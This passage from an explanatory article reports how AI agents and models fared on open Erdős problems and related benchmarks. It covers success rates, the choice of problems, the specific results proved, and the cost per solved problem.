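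The list was harder than all this suggests. By August 2026, Formal Conjectures had statements for 48 of the 65 catalogue entries that Bloom chose as the most interesting and difficult, so its contributors had not avoided the famous problems. Many of those problems were presumably among the agent's 344 failures.

The list had also lost some of its easiest problems before the run began. Barreto and Price started giving batches of Erdős problems to language models in December 2025, and DeepMind's other team had searched 700 problems by January. AlphaProof Nexus worked on what was left, so its 2.5% success rate may be lower than it would have been on the list a few months earlier.

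The other large test in the same preprint shows how much the choice of problems matters. The agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a success rate of 9%, which is more than three times its rate on the Erdős problems. Software had translated these conjectures into Lean, and Adamczewski and Bloom call their mathematical significance uncertain.

### Sixty-eight harder problems

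For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom selected problems from the 652 open in August 2026, requiring that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 statements, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

GPT-5.6 Sol settled none of Bloom's 68 problems, whereas Meta's agent h1 used the same model to settle eight of 236 open statements from Formal Conjectures, or 3.4%. At that rate, a model would fail on all 68 problems about one time in ten. The difference could be due to chance or to the different programs around the model, but it is also what one would expect if Bloom's problems are harder than a typical statement in the collection.

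The two problems that Astra solved are 126 and 74. Problem 126 is about the smallest possible number of different primes that divide at least one sum of two different members of a set of $n$ whole numbers. Astra proved that this number grows faster than $\log n$. Problem 74 is about infinite graphs that are almost bipartite, meaning that deleting a few edges can make the subgraph on any $n$ vertices bipartite. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grows with $n$, such a graph could still need infinitely many colours if neighbouring vertices must differ. Astra proved that three colours always suffice when the number grows slowly enough.

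With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. One of them, problem 1, dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It is about sets like {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which different subsets always have different sums. Pisier called these sets free. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers is always at least some fixed multiple of $2^n$. Astra disproved this 95 years later in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384.

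All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, but the benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. The previous section's rough estimate for DeepMind's run was $14,000 per proof. Two successes are too few for a precise comparison, but within about half a year, a similar amount of money was enough to solve problems from a much more demanding list.

In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of Bloom's 68 problems. By 29 October, 17 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, a quarter of the list, had been solved. All 17 were still open in August.
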